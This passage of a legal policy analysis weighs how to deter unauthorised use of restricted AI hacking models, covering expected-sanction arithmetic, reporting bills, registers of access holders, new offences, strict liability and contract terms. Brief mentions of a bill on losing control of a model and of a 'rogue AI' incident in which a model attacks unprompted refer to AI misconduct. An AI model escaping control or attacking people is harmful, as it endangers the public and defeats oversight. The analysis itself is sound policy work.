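In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating offenders as people who compare what they could gain from a crime with the penalty they expect. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Suppose a developer has a 30 per cent chance of noticing unauthorised use, investigators have a 50 per cent chance of identifying the user once it is noticed, and a court has a 40 per cent chance of being able to reach a user who has been identified. The penalty is $100,000. These figures are illustrative, not estimates.

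0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40 × $100,000 = $6,000

Of every 100 such users, six would pay $100,000 and 94 would pay nothing. The table shows the effect of changing one probability while the others stay the same.

| What improves | Expected sanction after a rise of 10 percentage points | Expected sanction if it becomes certain |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (30%) | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| Legal reach (40%) | $7,500 | $15,000 |
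| Identification (50%) | $7,200 | $12,000 |

Better detection helps most because it starts from the lowest probability. A legislature would have to raise the penalty to about $333,000 to match the effect of certain detection. But the same proportional increase in any factor has the same effect. For example, doubling any one of them, including the penalty, raises the expected sanction to $12,000. The best choice therefore also depends on what each improvement costs. A larger fine is easy to enact, but many users couldn't pay it. In a 2013 review of research on deterrence, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much better evidence for the effect of being caught than for the effect of harsher punishment.

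The average can also mislead. If the 40 per cent chance of legal reach means courts can reach every American user and no foreign one, American users face an expected sanction of $15,000 and foreign users face none. Better detection would not raise the expected sanction for foreign users, though it would let the developer cut them off sooner.

The weakest step also varies between the test cases. An analyst at an approved firm might have a 10 per cent chance of being detected, a 95 per cent chance of then being identified and a 90 per cent chance of facing a court, giving an expected sanction of $8,550. For the buyer of a stolen key, the same three chances might be 40, 10 and 30 per cent, giving $1,200. Better monitoring would do most to raise the analyst's expected sanction, and better identification would do most to raise the buyer's.

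The calculation assumes that the developer refers every identified user to the authorities. If it refers only half, the expected sanction falls from $6,000 to $3,000. The calculation also treats the use as a single event. If the 30 per cent chance of detection applied independently to each month, a person who continued for six months would have about an 88 per cent chance of being detected. Finally, the calculation omits the user's gain. An expected sanction of $6,000 might well deter a hobbyist, but it would do little to deter an extortionist who hoped to collect millions.

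Delay also matters because restricted capabilities don't stay rare for long. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published a joint report that cites an American developer's finding about a new Zhipu model, whose weights anyone can download. The developer reported that by September the model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. If a court fined somebody in 2027 for using Mythos Preview, the fine might discourage misuse of newer models, but it would come too late to stop other people from getting Mythos-level abilities.

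## Proposed mechanisms and the objections to them

Members of Congress introduced several AI security bills in 2026, but most responded to distillation or to the attack on Hugging Face. None of the bills discussed here would directly cover apparently harmless use by unapproved people, as in the Mythos Preview case. A legislature could fill that gap by requiring developers to report such use, registering access holders, creating a specific offence, or making developers pay for harm regardless of fault. Developers could also strengthen their contracts without waiting for legislation.

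### Reporting unauthorised use before anyone is hurt

The state frontier AI laws mostly require a report only after serious harm. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require reports even if no one was hurt. The Commerce Secretary would designate models that could threaten national security or public safety, and their developers would have seven days to report unauthorised access to the weights or an attempted theft with a credible chance of success. A violation could carry a penalty of up to $2 million, and each day it continued would count as a separate violation.

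The bill does not list the misuse of an account. It defines weights as internal parts of a model that are sufficient to reproduce or run it, and someone who only sends prompts does not obtain these. But a developer must also report near misses, in which a serious harm of a listed type was reasonably likely and only luck, or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards, prevented it. One example in the bill is "the absence of capability or intent on the part of a user", which is close to how the Mythos Preview group described itself. The developer could answer that people who wanted to build websites were never likely to cause serious harm. The bill allows the Secretary to settle the question by adding unauthorised use to the list.

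The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would also treat unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm. The bill would protect "nonpublic" weights, whereas California protects "unreleased" ones, so a restricted model's weights would clearly qualify. The bill does not mention accounts either. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still in committee in early September.

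Other bills would do less. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to report within 15 days if a model's unintended conduct killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage, or if they lost control of the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) notes that Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would make incident reporting voluntary.

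A developer that must report what it discovers may look less hard. Moran's bill reduces that risk by preventing courts and regulators from using a report against the developer that filed it, though they could still use evidence obtained independently. The bill does not give users the same protection. A report must name any known or suspected culprit, and the Secretary may pass it to the police. If a reporting duty led a developer to refer every user it identified instead of half of them, the expected sanction would double even if the penalty stayed the same.

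The other concern is that developers would have to file too many reports, since people often share passwords. American health-privacy rules offer a solution. A hospital must report a breach affecting 500 or more people within 60 days, but can report smaller breaches once a year. A developer could similarly report unauthorised use of a hacking model within days, and include leaked but unused keys in an annual report.

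### Registering access holders

With a public register of access holders, an authority could see who is supposed to have access to a restricted model and could exclude a person or company from every developer's programme at once. At present, a tester dismissed by one developer for sharing access can apply to another that does not know about the dismissal.

No current bill appears to propose such a register. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). Another proposal would make companies whose AI agents act for users on large online platforms register with the FTC and keep real-time records of what the agents do (DLA Piper, 2026). A bill reported by Axios would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for identifying who is behind an agent (*New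 bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026). These bills concern agents and the companies that supply them. The closest precedent for checking customers is a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, which would have made American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities. The Biden administration left office without completing it.

Registration with a federal agency would help most against customers who use false identities. It is uncertain whether lying to a developer violates the CFAA, but knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. An applicant who knowingly registered under a false identity would therefore commit a clear offence before using the model.

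Identity checks also create a new risk, because someone has to store the results. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that an attack on a company handling its customer support might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. A list of everyone with access to a powerful hacking model would be an even more attractive target, because thieves could use it to choose whose credentials to steal. Logs of security firms' prompts could reveal which systems the firms were repairing.

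A regulator could reduce the danger by recording that a person had passed an identity check without keeping the passport scan. The loss of privacy is also modest if the register covers a few thousand security professionals, many of whom already prove their identity to OpenAI or Anthropic. It would be much greater if the threshold gradually fell until ordinary chatbot customers had to register.

### Two existing registers

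The United States already registers people who handle two kinds of dangerous material. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together, covers dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax and ricin. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers those who make, supply or study controlled drugs.

| Question | Select agents | Controlled substances |
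|---|---|---|
| Who must register? | Organisations that hold, use or transfer a listed agent, fewer than 250 in all; the FBI also screens individuals who need access | About two million manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies, doctors and researchers; their employees and patients generally do not register |
| What must they record? | Stocks, each person's access, entries to secure areas, and transfers, which need advance approval | Quantities received, supplied and destroyed, with a stock count every two years |
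| What must they report? | Theft, loss or release, immediately, even if they recover the agent | Theft or significant loss, within one business day; distributors must also report suspicious orders |
| Who inspects? | The CDC or the Department of Agriculture, without notice if they choose | DEA investigators, normally with consent or a warrant |
| What can a breach cost? | Registration; civil fines of up to $250,000 for a person or $500,000 for an organisation, before inflation; up to five years in prison for unregistered possession | Registration; civil fines of up to $10,000 for many record-keeping breaches, before inflation; up to 20 years in prison for illegally supplying drugs such as fentanyl |

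The case of Texas A&M University shows how severe the pathogen rules can be. In February 2006 one of its researchers caught brucellosis after cleaning a chamber that had held the bacterium. The university told the CDC more than a year later, and only after the Sunshine Project, a watchdog group, asked for its records. Investigators then found that people without approval had access to listed agents. The CDC suspended all the university's work with such agents in June 2007, and the university paid $1 million the next year.

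The main drug case concerns McKesson, one of the largest American drug distributors. According to the Justice Department, the company processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled substances in Colorado between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 as suspicious. In 2017 it agreed to pay $150 million and suspend sales of controlled substances from several warehouses. It had already paid $13.25 million in 2008 over similar failings. The government could identify McKesson from the register and impose strong sanctions, but the company still overlooked suspicious customers for years while its sales grew. An AI developer that earns money from each request has a similar conflict of interest.

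### Whether the comparison holds for software

A stolen credential takes almost no effort to copy, and its owner still has the original, so a stock count would show nothing missing. Pathogens present a milder version of this problem. A thief can take a tiny sample and grow more, but still needs a laboratory, some skill and a way to move the material, whereas someone who copies a key can send it in a chat message.

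A developer can record every request to a hosted model and cancel a stolen key, whereas a laboratory cannot see what a thief does with a stolen sample or disable it remotely. A register for restricted models should therefore rely on usage records and quick revocation of access, and inspectors should check whether each session belonged to the person named. This would not work for stolen weights, which can be copied as easily as a key but cannot be revoked.

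The pathogen programme is a better model than the drug system for approving people. It is similar in size to the group of roughly 200 organisations that had access to Mythos Preview in June, and it screens individuals as well as their employers. The drug system generally lets employees work under their employer's registration, so a similar system for AI models would leave the authorities unaware of the tester in the contractor case. However, FBI screening of every applicant could be too slow for programmes that admit many individual users.

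The two kinds of danger also last for different lengths of time. Anthrax will be as deadly in ten years as it is now, so it is enough for the government to review its list of agents every two years. Other models may catch up with a restricted model within months.

### A proposal for tiered access

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a public system that would divide models into three tiers to decide who may use them. The first tier would be for learning, and anyone could use its models, even anonymously. The second would be for research and development, and would require more identification for more capable models. The third would contain the most capable models and admit only vetted organisations with a legitimate need, with identity checks, logs and revocation of access.

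Four indicators determine a model's tier: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in the field where people use it (D), and its intended use and demonstrated safety (S). Each indicator gives a number from 1 to 3, and the highest decides:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A coding model of moderate capability (2) that can act for long periods without supervision (3) would therefore be in the third tier. This rule is cautious, because a good score on one indicator cannot offset a bad score on another. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to define the tiers and oversee access, which developers currently do themselves.

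The proposal includes no fines, offences or other penalties. Accountability for the top tier is "contractual and institutional", and the only consequence specified for a user is loss of access. The proposal would provide better evidence by linking each session to an accountable party. In the contractor case, however, that party would be the tester, and punishing the strangers would require separate legislation.

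Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting the best models concentrates power in fewer hands, and that weights will leak or developers elsewhere will publish them. They claim only that tiers would make the spread of dangerous models harder and less frequent. They present no evidence of how large that effect would be.

### A specific offence

Existing computer-crime law covers most people who steal or borrow credentials. A new offence would matter most for approved users who break the conditions of their access, and for outsiders whose status depends on an unresolved point about authorisation. It could have two parts:

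1. using a model on an official list while knowing that the developer has not approved the use; and
2. giving somebody access to such a model while knowing that they are not approved.

No bill before Congress appears to contain this offence. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the CFAA to anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers could face criminal and civil liability if they had reason to know an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. The bill would therefore cover an outsider who used a restricted model without permission if the agent hacked a hospital, but not if the outsider only used it to build websites.

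The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, would double the fines for mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering when the offender uses AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The increase might not apply to a person who lies to get access to a model, because that person would not be using AI to commit the fraud. Like H.R. 8283, the BLADE Act targets foreign companies that distil American models. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) reports that the act would require a public list of these companies, followed by export controls and financial sanctions.

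Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, doubts the value of writing AI into the CFAA. He says in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. He was discussing agents that hack by themselves, but his point also applies to unauthorised use of restricted models. An offence tied to today's restricted models could soon become obsolete, while a broad one could criminalise breaking any AI company's terms.

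Security researchers would have particular reason to worry. A researcher might use a colleague's login to check whether a model's safeguards work, or send one prompt to prove that a vendor's system accepts expired keys. Journalists could also be at risk, because a careless definition of "use" might include asking for a demonstration like the one Bloomberg received.

The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy would not solve this, because it is guidance that the Department can withdraw. Congress would need to put the protection in the statute. Portugal amended its cybercrime law in December 2025 to protect people who look for security flaws in the public interest, do no more than necessary and report what they find promptly. An American version could add a defence for journalism and exclude from liability anyone who only watches a demonstration.

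Approved users need a narrower rule. The law could punish them for knowingly breaching a condition set by a public authority, such as a ban on building exploits for systems whose owners have not consented. That would cover an analyst who stockpiles exploits privately, without making it a crime to breach a company's terms of service. The prosecutor would still have to prove the analyst's purpose.

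### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. In the earlier hospital example, a developer was not negligent if it left out controls that cost $300,000 a year and would prevent an expected $110,000 in losses. Under strict liability, the developer still would not buy the controls, but it would bear the expected $110,000 in losses. It might then stop using a vendor whose testers were worth less than $110,000 to it.

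Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, which already carries strict liability. He also proposed compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Bills in Congress have generally been more cautious. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, says the AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products. But a passage quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) bases liability on a failure to take reasonable care, which is close to ordinary negligence.

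At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Hawley argued more broadly that companies whose faulty products hurt people should pay for the harm (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). That principle fits a model that attacks someone unprompted better than one that works as intended but is used by a thief. A developer could reasonably object that strict liability makes it pay even when it vetted users carefully and a criminal deceived it. Faced with that liability, the developer might refuse access to hospitals and small software projects that need help to repair their systems.

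The best reply is that the developer chose to create the danger, profits from it and can spread the cost among its customers, none of which is true of the hospital. The hospital would still have to prove that the restricted model made a difference, and a statute would have to allow recovery of purely financial losses.

Insurance would ensure that there was money to pay claims and give insurers a reason to inspect access controls. Nuclear power provides a precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American reactor must carry $500 million of insurance, and all operators contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more. However, insurers have decades of data on reactors and very little on unauthorised use of AI models. Some are already withdrawing from AI coverage, and in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced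 optional exclusions for generative AI.

Compulsory insurance would suit developers better than access holders. An insurer that expected to pay $110,000 a year would charge more than that, yet the small security firm in the earlier example paid Anthropic only $60,000. A shared fund financed by developers would not drive such firms out.

### Standard terms for everyone in the chain

Developers could do much of this by contract. A standard agreement could give them the right to inspect a vendor's access records, set the damages for each incident, and require every subcontractor and tester to sign a short promise directly to the developer. Privity generally limits contract claims to the parties, so the signed promise would let the developer sue a tester for breach, but not friends who used the tester's access.

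Defence contracts already contain similar provisions. A standard Pentagon clause requires contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it, preserve images of affected systems for at least 90 days, and impose the same duties on subcontractors that handle protected information. A pending U.S. Senate bill would impose similar requirements on companies that supply frontier models to a federal department, and would count unauthorised access to weights as an incident. The agent-identification bill that Axios described would press federal contractors to follow the NIST standards, which would otherwise be voluntary.

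Audits would make the promises easier to check. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to assess compliance with their safety frameworks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that audits of AI companies cover intentional misuse, including cyberattacks. An auditor following that advice would have reason to examine how a developer keeps out malicious users, but could still overlook harmless, unapproved use unless the contract or framework expressly mentioned it.

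A fixed charge of $200,000 per incident may be reasonable for a vendor with a $2 million contract, but a court might refuse to impose it on a freelance tester who had no chance to negotiate. A smaller sum, together with a duty to identify everyone who had used the access, would be easier to defend, and the names could be more useful to the developer than the money.

A developer may hesitate to impose stricter terms on vendors than its rivals do, since vendors could prefer to work for those rivals. Developers that agreed on terms together might attract antitrust scrutiny, particularly if they fixed payments to vendors. Hawley opposes giving AI companies an antitrust exemption, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. A government buyer or NIST could publish the terms instead, and each developer could decide whether to adopt them.

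### Small firms and foreign defenders

Complying with any of these designs costs money, which large companies can more easily afford. JPMorganChase has lawyers and compliance staff to complete a registration. A volunteer who maintains widely used open-source software may have neither, even though a flaw in that software would be very useful to attackers. Restricted access could therefore leave the least protected systems with the worst tools. It could also help established security firms keep out competitors, because only approved firms could offer services built on the best models.

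Foreign defenders face a similar problem. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that allied countries need the same cyber capabilities that lead governments to restrict a model. It criticises the June 2026 directive for punishing allies indiscriminately, and warns that unexplained restrictions push users towards rival suppliers. It recommends arrangements to preserve access for national cybersecurity agencies, critical infrastructure operators and incident responders even when a government restricts general access.

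These objections are good reasons to design the rules carefully, but they do not show that everyone should have access. A regulator could publish its criteria, decide applications within a fixed period and allow appeals. It could also let a university or national cybersecurity agency sponsor small projects and handle their paperwork. The FRONTIER Act already adjusts duties to size, since its licensed outside assessments apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A similar scale for access holders would help, although a small firm with a very capable model can still do serious damage.

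### When open models catch up

A more basic objection is that the restricted capabilities may soon be widely available elsewhere. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that Logan Graham, who leads safety testing at Anthropic, expected other leading AI companies to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 18 months. If the American developer's finding about Zhipu's downloadable model is right, that model matched Mythos Preview at building exploits in about five months.

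Legislation is slower. Moran's bill would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment just to decide which models to cover. If a regulator then took six months to approve restrictions on each new model, open models might overtake some of those models before the rules applied. Restricting an open model's users would not help much either. Özcan and colleagues note that Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's open models for military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

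But a five-month lead can still be valuable, because defenders can use it to repair flaws before attackers get a similar tool. Developers also keep producing stronger models, so restricting the newest ones may remain worthwhile even if no single restriction lasts. The argument is weaker where defenders cannot install repairs quickly, as often happens in hospitals and factories.

The law could set criteria for restricted models in advance and end a model's special status once people can download an equally capable one. The EU's Code of Practice already has a similar exception to its security commitment. Someone who broke the rules while the restriction was in force could still face a penalty, but nobody would need a licence for a capability that was freely available.

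### The designs applied to the test cases

The table assumes that lawmakers write the reporting duty and the offence to cover accounts as well as weights.

| Test case | Reporting duty | Registration | Specific offence | Strict liability or insurance | Standard terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider using a contractor's access | Authorities can question the tester early | Tester loses approval everywhere; strangers lose nothing | Covers the tester and any stranger who knew | Pays victims, if there are any | Vendor pays a fixed sum; tester must name the strangers |
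| Buyer of stolen credentials | May link thefts from several companies | Little effect on the buyer | Adds little to existing law | Pays victims even if nobody finds the buyer | Company that lost the key may pay; buyer does not |
| Customer with a false identity | Helps other developers spot the same applicant | Lying to the agency is a crime | Removes doubt about permission gained by fraud | Gives insurers a reason to demand better checks | Little use against a front company without assets |
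| Approved user who exceeds the purpose | Applies only if it includes breaches of purpose | Firm and analyst risk losing approval | Closes the gap if a public authority sets the conditions | Helps victims, but does nothing about unused exploits | Firm pays a fixed sum; an audit may find the misuse |

Of the proposed mechanisms, only the new offence would directly penalise strangers who had borrowed a contractor's access and harmed nobody, but existing law probably covers most of them already. Identifying them matters more than creating another penalty. A reporting duty and a tester's promise to name them would help identify them, and would threaten security research much less than a broad new crime. A narrow offence would add most in the analyst's case, where the firm's identity is already known but the law on forbidden purposes falls short.
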